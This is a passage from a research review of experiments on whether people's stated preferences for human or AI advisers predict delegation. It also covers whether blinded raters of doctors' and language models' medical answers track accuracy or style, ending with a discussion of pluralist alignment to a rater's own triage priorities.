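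Fudenberg and Liang consider only an AI that is fully aligned with or fully opposed to the hospital. They leave open whether the one-for-one exchange would hold for partial alignment. They also consider a single round of decisions, whereas a hospital that used the AI repeatedly could learn from the results.

### Raters who are not ideal

Real raters don't calculate expected costs, and an evaluator might prefer that. A medic who ignored skill entirely would pick Agent A over Agent B. That would be a poor decision, but she would have correctly identified the agent that shares her priorities. Lee's experiment can't show whether people ignore skill in this way, because the collaborators with different goals also did badly on the participants' targets.

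Participants in experiments by Rolison and colleagues and by Schaap and colleagues responded strongly to differences in performance. Raters like these would probably pick B for much the same reason an ideal delegator would, though they may also be wrong about how an AI will choose.

An evaluator could reduce rating errors by hiding the source, removing differences in style and giving raters more time, but an ideal rater, who made no errors, would still pick B. Better judgement could even make a rater's choice a worse guide to alignment, if it helps her notice which agent is more skilled.

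Competence matters even in triage dilemmas with no right answer, because the decision-maker still has to work out which patient is bleeding internally. An evaluator can test such factual judgements separately, or give every decision-maker the same verified facts so that only their priorities differ. It also helps to compare a system with a baseline built from the same system, as DARPA suggested, because systems from different developers probably differ in both skill and priorities, and a medic's preference between them could reflect either.

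## Do people follow the adviser they say they prefer?

A medic who says she would delegate to one decision-maker rather than another is predicting her own behaviour. If in practice she would hand the same cases to both, or overrule both equally often, her answer is a poor guide to how she would use either. Psychologists have mostly tested such predictions with advice, asking people which source they prefer and then observing what they do with the advice they get.

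### Forecasts from people, algorithms and both

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events, received advice and could then revise their forecasts. They also said which source of advice they preferred. They favoured humans on politics and algorithms on economics. In the second study, they preferred hybrid advice, which combines the two, to either source alone, whatever the subject.

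These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was relative to them. Suppose someone puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30% and an adviser puts it at 60%. On these results, the adviser's forecast would have about the same effect whether it came from a person or an algorithm, if both were equally confident.

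*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) sums up three studies of this kind. People clearly preferred hybrid advice, but when they received advice by default, they revised their forecasts only about half the time, with no detectable difference between sources. Treating the sources alike was reasonable, because the advice in every condition came from pooling many people's judgements. Their mistake was to revise too rarely, since the advice would have made them more accurate on average.

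Their preferences did predict which adviser they picked. In the third study, people chose hybrid advice more often than the alternatives, even when seeing advice reduced their possible bonus. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two further experiments, in which people had to request advice from an adviser of their choice before deciding whether to revise their forecasts. People again tended to choose hybrids, but those who did revised their forecasts no differently from those who chose another source. Offering hybrid advice also did not make forecasts more accurate, although Himmelstein had predicted it would. People who pick a hybrid may differ from people who pick an algorithm, so comparing their revisions gives weaker evidence than random assignment would, but the result agrees with the earlier studies.

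Delegating is more like choosing an adviser than revising a forecast, because a delegator commits before she sees the decision. These experiments therefore give no reason to think that people who say they would delegate to a hybrid would back out. But someone might delegate her forecasts to a hybrid rather than an algorithm even if she would accept forecasts equally often from both when she saw them one at a time. Her preference would be genuine, but an evaluator could not infer from it whose forecasts she agreed with.

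People who are more likely to want advice can be less responsive to it. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* analyses a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance. The consumers whom the researchers expected to respond most to the advice were less likely to ask for it. If delegation works the same way, the people who say they are keen to involve an AI may be those whose decisions it would change least.

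### The same advice with three histories

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) examines a subtler preference about how developers build an AI adviser. Developers often must choose which information a model will use, a step called feature selection. They can leave this choice to an algorithm, ask an expert in the field, or combine the two.

The 216 UK participants each made 40 judgements with a model's help, 20 about whether a patient had cardiovascular disease and 20 about whether the home team had won a football match. They saw 12 facts about each case, six of which the model also used, and earned £0.20 for each correct answer. They saw the model's advice only when it contradicted their first answer, and could then switch.

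About half the participants chose who would select the model's six facts, once for the medical cases and once for football. They picked the expert and algorithm together 48% of the time, the expert alone 32% and the algorithm alone 20%. The other participants got one of the three methods at random. The model actually used the same six facts under every method, so everyone received the same advice and only what they were told about who selected the facts differed.

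Participants switched to the model's answer in 45% of the 2,669 disagreements, and the selection method had no statistically significant effect. Kornowicz and Thommes conclude that people relied equally on all three methods, but their data can't establish that. For a participant who would switch 45% of the time if an algorithm had selected the facts, their statistical model estimates a rate of about 50% with the combined method, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, of roughly 41% to 60%. People may have relied somewhat more on the method they liked best, but the data give no sign of a gap as wide as the one in popularity, where more than twice as many people preferred the combined method as preferred the algorithm.

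The experiment also didn't measure whether each person relied more on the method they preferred, because participants who chose always got their favourite and nobody asked the others what theirs was. The closest test is to compare the two groups. About a third of the participants assigned a method at random would have got their favourite by chance, so if people follow their favourites more, those who chose should have switched more often. The estimated difference was in that direction but small, equivalent to a rise from 45% to 49%, and not statistically significant.

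Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered much more. Each extra point of confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the chance of switching to the model's answer by about half a percentage point, so someone who was 40 points surer about one patient than another would be about 20 percentage points less likely to switch on the first. Participants were also about 18 percentage points more likely to switch on medical cases than on football. They would have done better to switch more often, since the model was right in 62% of the disagreements and their final answers were right in 47%.

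Kornowicz and Thommes acknowledge that the method of feature selection may have been too weak a cue. Participants could see the six facts during the task and judge for themselves whether they were sensible. But studies with a sharper contrast between advisers have also found a gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. In *Algorithms in selection decisions*, Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby Meyer asked 1,077 people to make selection decisions using a test that was skewed by irrelevant attributes such as gender or race. According to Kornowicz and Thommes, participants explicitly preferred a human adviser to an algorithm but used the advice of both equally. Kornowicz and Thommes also cite an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl on delegation itself, in which people tended to delegate to humans rather than machines, although their trust in the two did not differ.

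### When the measure changes the answer

Asking people which adviser they prefer may also lead to a different conclusion than measuring how far they take advice. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) started from conflicting results in earlier studies. In studies where people predicted an outcome from several clues, such as Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions experiments, they preferred an algorithm's forecasts when they didn't learn the outcomes and human forecasts when they did. Studies of time series, in which people extend a sequence such as monthly sales, found the reverse.

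The two sets of studies differed in both task and measure. The studies with clues asked people which forecasts they preferred, while the time-series studies measured how people used advice. Harvey and De Baets ran a time-series experiment that asked for preferences, and the disagreement about the effects of feedback disappeared. This suggests that the difference in measures, rather than tasks, had produced the disagreement. The evidence is indirect, because they compared their results with those of earlier advice-taking studies. A stronger test would take both measures from the same people on the same forecasts.

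An evaluator who wants to know whether people lose faith in a system after seeing its results could thus get opposite answers by asking people which adviser they prefer and by measuring how much advice they take. The preferences also changed easily. In a second experiment, Harvey and De Baets found that showing people how accurate each kind of forecast was could remove the effect of feedback. In two more, they found that the labels on the forecasts influenced people's choices.

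### Delegating one case after another

In practice, people usually decide whether to delegate case by case. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) had 240 people in the US make 12 such decisions each. Participants saw a person's age, education, occupation and working hours, and either judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year or let an AI judge. They didn't see the AI's answer before choosing, and they got no feedback. They earned a small bonus for each correct result.

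Before starting, participants rated how capable they and the AI were at the task in general. For each case they then rated how well suited they and the AI were to solving it. One group got no further information. The others could consult charts of how income varied with people's characteristics, charts of how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, or both.

Participants' general opinions of the AI carried over only partly to their ratings of it on individual cases. In the group without charts, a participant whose general rating was 10 points higher gave case ratings about 5 points higher. In the group with both sets of charts, the difference was only about 1 point.

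Participants without charts also rated the AI about 10 points higher on individual cases than in general. They rated themselves on the same two kinds of scale with no such gap, so a difference between the scales probably isn't the whole explanation. Spitzer and Holstein call the gap "AI optimism" and treat it as a bias. But the AI was right 77% of the time on data held back from its training, and participants' average ratings of it on individual cases were lower, at 68% to 75%. Participants may instead have been too pessimistic when rating the AI in general.

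These judgements strongly influenced delegation. Participants delegated more when they felt less capable than usual, and when they thought the AI was better suited to the case than to the task in general. The judgements were much less related to whether the final answer was correct. In the group without charts, the coefficient for participants' confidence in themselves was −3.07 for delegation and −0.36 for correctness. For their confidence in the AI, it was 1.12 for delegation and 0.16 for correctness, which was not statistically significant.

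Spitzer and Holstein take this as evidence that people misjudge when delegating will help. Part of the difference, though, arises because delegating affects the result only when either the person or the AI is right and the other is wrong. If the AI is right 77% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time (an invented figure), and their errors are unrelated, that happens in about 39% of cases. This doesn't explain why results were worse in cases where participants felt unusually capable. They kept more of those cases for themselves, and their extra confidence was not a reliable sign that they would get them right. Even a complete record of what people delegate would therefore not show how well the delegate serves them.

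Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, tracked people's choices during a live task. They recruited 21 players from a chess club to play a variant in which two partners share every move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses the move. Each player had an AI partner and could change roles on every turn.

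Before the games, 13 of the 21 players said they would rather be the brain if their partner was weaker or about as strong, and 14 said they would rather be the hand if their partner was stronger. During the games, players were the hand on 609 moves and the brain on 558, and they switched roles on 405, or about 35%. They had to work out the AI's strength from its moves. One player began restricting the AI's options after an early move lost a knight. Others became the hand when they had too many options to consider, and a few used easy turns to test what the AI would do.

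Players can switch roles often without contradicting themselves. A player who wants to be the brain with a weak partner and the hand with a strong one will switch whenever she changes her mind about the partner. Nargund and colleagues don't report whether individual players' stated preferences predicted their roles. The AI also makes half of each move in either role, so neither role is a simple case of delegating or keeping control. But an evaluator who had recorded only "prefers to be the brain" would often have been wrong about what players did next. Moves after a switch were also worse, losing an average of 0.79 of a pawn's value compared with 0.60 when players kept their role. Players may have switched when they were already struggling, so the switch itself may not have caused the worse moves.

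With more experience, people can abandon their initial preference. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* covers five studies with 1,351 participants. In four of them, people chose repeatedly between lotteries with unknown odds while a human and an algorithm gave conflicting advice. They learned to prefer whichever adviser recommended the option that usually turned out better, and this often overturned their initial preference.

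An option that is better most of the time can still be worse on average. Suppose one lottery pays $1 more than another nine times out of ten and $20 less the tenth time. Choosing it over the other costs the player an average of $1.10 per round. A delegator who learns from experience which option usually does better would come to favour a triage system that does slightly better than its rival with most casualties but occasionally makes a terrible mistake.

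### Why preference and use come apart

One likely reason is that hypothetical answers have no consequences, so people have little reason to think hard about them. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares the results of five field studies that tried to change people's behaviour with answers to hypothetical versions of the same situations. The hypothetical answers indicated the direction of the real effects but gave an imprecise estimate of their size. In the title of a 2024 preprint, listed in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Logg and Schlund propose the difference between hypothetical and real judgements as a simple explanation of why some studies find algorithm aversion and others algorithm appreciation.

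That can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion when participants' pay depended on their choice, and Himmelstein's participants still chose hybrid advice when it cost them part of their bonus. In the 2025 experiments, charging for advice made people more selective about asking for it, and they gained more accuracy when they did. But even when money is at stake, a preference for one source over another is not a judgement about what those sources recommend.

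People also seem to weigh advice case by case. In the forecasting and feature-selection experiments, their response depended on how the advice compared with their own view and how sure they were of that view. Both change from one case to the next, even when the adviser stays the same. A medic might sincerely prefer human colleagues and still accept an AI's decision about a casualty whose injuries puzzle her.

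General attitudes may also matter less once people have more specific information. This would explain why Spitzer and Holstein's participants relied so little on their general opinion of the AI when they had both sets of charts. Neither set alone produced a statistically significant reduction in this reliance, so a little information may not be enough.

This last explanation applies better to advice than to delegation. Someone taking advice can look at the recommendation and forget its source, but a delegator has no recommendation to look at. Attitudes to the source may therefore influence delegators more than the advice experiments suggest. This would fit Zehnle and colleagues' finding that people are more averse to AI with extensive autonomy.

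### Preferences formed by reading decisions

A defender of delegation studies can reply that most of this evidence concerns the wrong kind of preference. Himmelstein and Budescu's participants preferred a category, such as algorithms or hybrids, whereas McVay and colleagues' medics chose between particular, unlabelled decision-makers after reading what each had done. The medics' preferences were therefore based on the content of the decisions, and content is what people respond to when they use advice. If a medic picks the decision-maker whose choices were closest to hers, its next choices will probably be close to hers too, and she will have less reason to overrule them.

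This argument is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have tested it directly. A test would first have medics read unlabelled decisions and choose a delegate, as they do now. Each medic would then work through new casualties with both decision-makers, choosing case by case whether to delegate and whether to take a decision back. If the defence is right, she should delegate more often to the one she chose and take fewer decisions back from it. Telling half the medics that both decision-makers are AIs would show whether this still holds when people know the source.

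The nearest evidence comes from Park and colleagues. Their participants first read advice and picked the adviser they preferred, then picked advisers for new tasks. In the new tasks, participants moved towards advisers that recommended what their values favoured, and away from one that argued from their values but recommended something else. So even preferences formed by reading actual advice may not carry over unchanged. But the new tasks gave the advisers different roles and let participants refuse all of them, and either change could have caused the shift. In both stages, the study recorded which adviser people picked, not whether they followed it.

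In the chess games, the loss of a knight changed one player's opinion of the delegate. One surprising decision could change a medic's opinion too, so the choice she makes after reading several decisions might predict only her first few delegations well. To detect this, an experiment would have to run long enough for the preferred system to make a visible mistake.

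## Can raters who do not know the source tell right answers from wrong ones?

A chess player can see that something has gone wrong when an AI partner loses a knight, but a medic reading an AI's triage decisions may not notice that it mistook internal bleeding for a bruise. A mistake she doesn't notice can't make her less willing to delegate. To study how people judge medical answers, researchers have shown them answers from doctors and from language models without saying which were which.

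Most of these studies used models from 2022 to 2024 that developers have since replaced, so the error rates they found don't describe current models. How readers reacted to wrong answers is more likely to hold for newer systems. To measure that reaction, researchers need a way to establish which answers are right without relying on the raters, and few of the studies have one.

### Preference without a test of accuracy

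Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that people had posted on AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Clinicians who did not know the source compared a doctor's reply to each question with one from ChatGPT (version 3.5). According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), the clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words, and the doctors' averaged 52.

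The clinicians rated the quality of the information but did not assess its factual accuracy, as Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. The clinicians may have preferred ChatGPT's answers because more of those answers were right, or because they were fuller and kinder.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison using 1,454 US adults as raters and 65 of the original questions, chosen at random. Each participant imagined being the patient, read one answer and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers varied both who actually wrote the answer and who they said had written it.

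| Written by | Described as | Empathy | Trust | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | a physician's | 3.65 | 3.94 | 4.19 |
| ChatGPT | a chatbot's | 3.30 | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician | a physician's | 2.58 | 3.12 | 3.22 |
| Physician | a chatbot's | 2.33 | 2.76 | 3.10 |

ChatGPT's answers got the highest ratings when participants thought a physician had written them. On average, participants trusted ChatGPT's text 0.82 points more than the physicians' text, and the physician label added 0.36 points. Participants here also preferred human doctors, but this preference was weaker than their preference for ChatGPT's text.

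The estimate for the label is less reliable than the one for the text. Ruben and colleagues dropped anyone who couldn't correctly name the answer's stated author, which left 978 people who had read "physician" and only 476 who had read "chatbot". If people in the chatbot groups failed this check more often, perhaps because they didn't believe the label, those who remained may have differed in their attitude to AI from those who were dropped.

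To find out what participants were responding to, eleven research assistants scored the answers for 13 features, without knowing that a chatbot had written any of them. On a scale from 1 to 3, ChatGPT's answers scored higher than the physicians' for validating the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and for structure (2.04 against 1.29), and slightly higher for praising the patient for seeking help (1.26 against 1.09). The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed (1.11 for ChatGPT against 2.42 for the physicians). ChatGPT's answers also contained more medical information (2.07 against 1.51), so warmth didn't account for all of their extra length. But the assistants didn't check whether the information was correct.

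### Answers sorted by accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, came closer to testing whether ratings follow accuracy. They collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with yes counting as 3 points, maybe as 2 and no as 1. The researchers classed answers totaling at least 10 points as high accuracy and the other 44% as low accuracy.

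Three hundred lay people took part in three experiments, about 100 in each. Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. All three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length can't explain the results, though it might in the study by Ayers and colleagues.

In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right between 50% and 53% of the time, so hiding the source worked. In another, 96 people rated the answers without any information about the source:

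| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The high-accuracy answers scored best on every measure, and significantly better than the doctors' answers on all but the last. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on any measure.

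Participants' ratings therefore rose only slightly with accuracy. The gap in trust between high- and low-accuracy answers was 0.20 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, participants would trust a randomly chosen high-accuracy answer more than a low-accuracy one about 56% of the time. That is little better than guessing and close to the rate that Steyvers and colleagues found.

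The accuracy labels are open to doubt, however. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" scored 9, so it counted as low accuracy. The four physicians also knew that an AI had written every answer, and three of them rated the AI's answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors'. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to rate both sets of answers without knowing the source, and they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than the label suggests, and lay people who rated them highly may have been less mistaken than they appear.

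The published summary of MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* describes participants as inclined to follow "potentially harmful medical advice". The physicians who sorted the answers rated them for accuracy, completeness and strength, but not for harm.

The comparison between high and low accuracy is also not a true experiment. GPT-3 wrote one answer to each question, so the high- and low-accuracy answers respond to different questions, and participants may have found some questions easier to judge than others. A cleaner test would use two versions of the same answer that differ only in the fact that makes one wrong.

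The doctors' answers were also an undemanding benchmark. Participants found them harder to understand than even the low-accuracy AI answers (3.97 against 4.48 out of 5), and some contain typing errors and broken sentences.

The figures still allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy affected trust compared with other factors. Weighting the two groups of AI answers by their shares of the original 150 gives the AI an average trust rating of 4.17, which is 0.32 points above the doctors'. The physicians who didn't know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy, so much of that lead probably came from something else, such as clearer writing. The lead is also larger than the 0.20-point gap between the AI's more accurate and less accurate answers. An evaluator who used these ratings to compare GPT-3 with the doctors would therefore have measured mainly differences in writing rather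 than accuracy.

The remaining 100 participants read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. These descriptions generally had little effect. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not significantly raise trust in low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues suggest that trust rises only when an accurate answer comes from a trusted source. That is possible, but a significant effect for one set of answers and not the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

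### Dangers that patients missed

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison, run in 2023 with a stronger model, GPT-4. The 100 questions came from a German website where specialists answer patients. Sixty-four patients and 15 specialists rated the answers without knowing whether GPT-4 or one of the site's doctors had written them. The 15 specialists, three for each branch of medicine, also rated correctness and flagged advice that could do harm.

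Patients rated GPT-4's answers more useful (4.04 against 2.98 out of 5), and specialists rated them more correct (4.51 against 3.55). Patients therefore preferred the source that specialists judged more correct.

Specialists flagged 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers as potentially harmful and rated these lower than the rest for correctness (3.84 against 4.62) and usefulness (3.93 against 4.59), but patients rated the flagged answers about as useful as the rest. Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients can't recognise dangerous advice by themselves, and point out that doing so often takes specialised knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

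That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three specialists flagged the answer, so the other two saw no danger either. The specialists' lower ratings also partly result from the method, because someone who has just flagged an answer as harmful is unlikely to call it useful.

### Evaluators who recognised the chatbot

Krichevsky and colleagues got the opposite result to Ayers and colleagues. They compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 70 questions with replies from the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School. Hospital staff, nearly all physicians, had sent the questions to the centre in 2023. Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, judged each pair of answers. They preferred the centre's reply in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, even though ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long (a median of 186 words against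 77).

Accuracy seems a likely reason. The evaluators found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 6% to 17% of the centre's. One of ChatGPT's serious errors was describing Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The centre's worst errors were omissions, such as failing to mention that a patient's blood-pressure drug could cause depression.

But the evaluators agreed much more closely on which answer was better than on which answers contained errors. Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was .943 for preference and .486 for errors. Part of the disagreement about errors arose because evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error.

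The evaluators' high agreement on which answers they preferred may have little to do with what the answers said. Krichevsky and colleagues removed phrases that would identify the chatbot and labelled the answers A and B in random order, but the evaluators still identified ChatGPT's answer in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the study was blinded in form only, and the evaluators were among the paper's authors.

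Only 3 of the 210 choices went to ChatGPT. If those three were on different questions, and the researchers recorded each choice as "A" or "B", alpha comes to the .943. Three raters who simply spotted the chatbot and voted against it every time would have had an alpha of 1. Recording the actual choices as "physician" or "chatbot" would give an alpha of about 0, because when nearly every choice is "physician", chance alone produces nearly perfect agreement.

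The errors that the evaluators noticed can't fully explain their preferences either. The most experienced evaluator found no factual error in 31 of ChatGPT's answers and still preferred the centre's reply to each of them. Those answers may have been less relevant or less complete, or the evaluator may have marked them down for coming from a chatbot.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers with those in a published book of questions and answers about inflammatory bowel disease, written mainly by specialists. Three doctors and three patients who did not know the source chose the two about equally often, preferring ChatGPT in 48.4% of 1,578 choices.

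Versions of the same model won 79% of comparisons with forum replies, 48% with a published book, and 0% to 3% with a specialist service. Staff at that service typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on a reply, and a senior physician approved each one. The questions, languages and raters also differed, so the effort behind the human answers can't fully explain the results. Still, raters who prefer an AI to doctors may be reacting to how little time the doctors had.

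### Newer models and the length of answers

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, a much more capable model. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians answered 144 questions about 12 invented patients, using real glucose readings. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions with the help of clinical guidelines. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the clinicians rated the AI's answers and one another's, all unlabelled. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 out of 5, and the clinicians' averaged 3.58.

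Its answers were again much longer, averaging 211 words against the clinicians' 73, although the researchers had suggested that clinicians write 150 to 250. Guo and colleagues added word count to their statistical model and found no significant relationship between length and overall quality. Among the clinicians' answers, longer ones got lower ratings for empathy, by about 0.24 points for every extra 100 words.

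This is fairly good evidence that the AI didn't win on length alone. But most clinicians wrote far less than the AI, so there were few human and AI answers of similar length to compare. Word count also leaves out headings, tone and other features of style, some of which MedArena's adjustment covered. The clinicians could often recognise the AI's style. When they made a definite guess about the source, they were right 87.5% of the time.

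The clinicians also disagreed about which answers were accurate. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between answers rather than between raters or random noise, was only 0.087 for accuracy, compared with 0.324 for empathy. With 432 ratings for each source, the averages can still differ clearly despite this noise.

As in Hannover, much of the agreement that did exist may have been about which side wrote better answers, rather than which individual answers were good. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.272 across all answers, but 0.154 among the AI's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians', which means the clinicians hardly agreed on which of their colleagues' answers were better.

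### Where the lead is largest

In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 led by 1.06 points on empathy and 0.99 on giving patients clear next steps, but by only 0.56 on accuracy. If raters valued accuracy most, AI systems that win these comparisons should have a large lead on it.

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, found a similar pattern with an AI system that answers patients' questions after they leave a clinic or hospital. They ran it with four underlying models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. Sixteen physicians who didn't know the source of the answers scored responses to 85 real questions for accuracy and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 3. With GPT-5, the system's answers scored 2.49 for accuracy and 2.44 for completeness, while the doctors' original replies scored 2.28 and 2.05.

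Guan and colleagues put the system's average lead at 7.5% for accuracy and 16.1% for completeness. Averaging the scores they report for the four models gives smaller leads, of about 6% and 15%. Either way, the lead on completeness was more than twice the lead on accuracy. They attribute this to the doctors' lack of time. The doctors handled 40 to 60 enquiries per shift and left out details that were useful but not urgent, whereas the AI's answers did not need to be short.

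In both studies the accuracy scores were the raters' own opinions. A more complete answer may deserve its higher rating, but a rater who likes an answer for other reasons may also assume that it is right. In Yan and colleagues' study, ratings of overall quality correlated at .84 with both accuracy ratings and empathy ratings, so raters who thought well of an answer overall tended to rate it highly on both. Good answers may be better in every respect, or a good impression may have spread from one rating to the others, and the ratings alone can't show which.

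Research in this area has focused on how answers come across. Richter and colleagues' review covers ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025, and it excluded studies that measured only diagnostic accuracy. In the review's pooled analysis of four of the ten, AI answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher on empathy than physicians' answers, so an AI answer would seem more empathetic than a physician's about 76% of the time. The true figure may differ, because results varied widely between studies and the review reports Yan and colleagues' overall quality scores as empathy scores. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial.

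Raters who find an AI clearly more empathetic can still prefer physicians' answers if they notice that those are more useful. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (2024), which concerns questions from autistic patients in China, ChatGPT scored 3.64 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 3.13. Richter and colleagues report that the evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 46.9% of cases, ChatGPT's in 34.9% and another chatbot's in the rest. The evaluators also rated the physicians' answers as slightly more useful.

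### What expertise changes

Experts notice more possible mistakes. In Hannover, the evaluator with 23 years of experience reported errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, while the two less experienced doctors reported errors in 32 and 23. That evaluator also found the most errors in the human replies. In Yan and colleagues' study, the doctors rated the specialists' answers as more accurate than ChatGPT's, but the difference was small and might not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

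However, more reported errors may not mean more real ones, because none of these studies had an independent list of mistakes to check the experts against. Guo and colleagues' clinicians agreed little with one another, which suggests that one specialist's opinion is a poor substitute for such a list. Averaging three clinicians' accuracy ratings raised their reliability from 0.087 to 0.223. By the standard formula for averaging raters, reaching 0.8, a common benchmark for good reliability, would take about 42 clinicians per answer. Fewer might be enough if the answers varied more in quality, because raters agree more easily when some answers are plainly bad.

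Blinding can also be less effective with expert raters. Shekar and colleagues' lay participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors', but the doctors in Hannover and most of Guo and colleagues' clinicians could. Expertise may not be the only reason, because the doctors and clinicians judged newer models whose answers had more recognisable patterns. Still, experts recruited to catch mistakes may also recognise the AI's answers, and their opinion of AI may then affect their ratings.

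For delegation studies, it would be safer to establish which answers are correct before anyone rates them. Researchers could plant known errors in some of the answers, or have a separate panel agree on the correct ones, and then measure how closely each rater's preferences match correctness.

### From rating an answer to delegating a decision

None of these studies asked raters whom they would let decide. The closest measure is Shekar and colleagues' question about following the advice, and ratings on it did not differ significantly among the three kinds of answer. Even for that question, participants imagined being a patient who had read the advice and could still ignore it.

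Choosing a delegate is in one way easier than spotting a wrong answer, because an evaluator only needs to know which system is right more often. Suppose one system gives only high-accuracy answers and another only low-accuracy ones, and a rater trusts the more accurate answer 56% of the time. Over 400 independent comparisons, she would have about a 99% chance of favouring the more accurate system overall.

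But more comparisons only reduce random error. In Shekar and colleagues' data, part of the AI's lead over the doctors seemed unrelated to accuracy, and that part was larger than the gap in ratings between the AI's own high- and low-accuracy answers. If a less accurate system had a similar advantage in clarity, raters would tend to favour it however many comparisons they made.

Supervising a system after delegating to it is harder than picking the better system, because the supervisor must catch individual mistakes. A rater who is right 56% of the time would be little help with that, even if her ratings had correctly identified the better system.

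An AI's answer may also be rated highly because the AI didn't make a decision. Guo and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to avoid telling patients to start a drug or change a dose, and to refer them to their care team when their readings suggested a risk. The model scored 0.91 points higher than the clinicians on questions about medication and treatment, but the clinicians were rating it as a source of explanations.

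*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this distinction can matter. GPT-4 answered 4,257 real enquiries from cancer patients in China, which the researchers separated into requests for an explanation and requests for help with a treatment decision. The researchers removed the chatbot's disclaimers, and twenty cancer patients then rated its answers and the original doctors' in random order. Three oncologists judged accuracy.

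Patients found 78% of each source's explanations at least moderately trustworthy. For treatment decisions, the figure was 93% for the doctors and 51% for GPT-4, although the oncologists judged 98% of the doctors' answers and 97% of GPT-4's fully accurate. Patients also found GPT-4's treatment answers less complete, but the oncologists did not. Some patients may have recognised the chatbot and not wanted it to advise on their treatment. An evaluator who asked these patients only about explanations would have concluded that they trusted GPT-4 and the doctors equally.

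## Is deciding as the rater would the same as being aligned?

Evaluators can check a medical answer against the facts. For a triage dilemma with no agreed answer, they use the rater's own choice as the standard, which is unreliable if the rater chooses poorly.

A medic with a high affiliation focus puts casualties from her own unit ahead of others. The results from the DARPA programme suggest that she'll tend to trust a system that does the same and prefer it to one that doesn't. She is right that the system decides as she would, but whether it is aligned depends on whether anyone should want it to decide that way.

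### When matching the person is the aim

Pluralists think the AI should decide as the rater would. McVay and colleagues contrast their approach with "universal and static alignment", which applies one standard to everyone. They want systems that people can adjust to a particular user, task and setting. If two experienced medics reasonably disagree about whether to search for more casualties or stay with those they have found, a system with one fixed rule would overrule one of them for no good reason.

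The objection is that some preferences are biases. When experts disagree about a decision, some of their positions may be unacceptable. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows medics to prioritize wounded soldiers only for urgent medical reasons. A medic who treats a comrade's broken leg before a stranger's internal bleeding breaks that rule, and so does a system that copies her, no matter how many of her colleagues would do the same.

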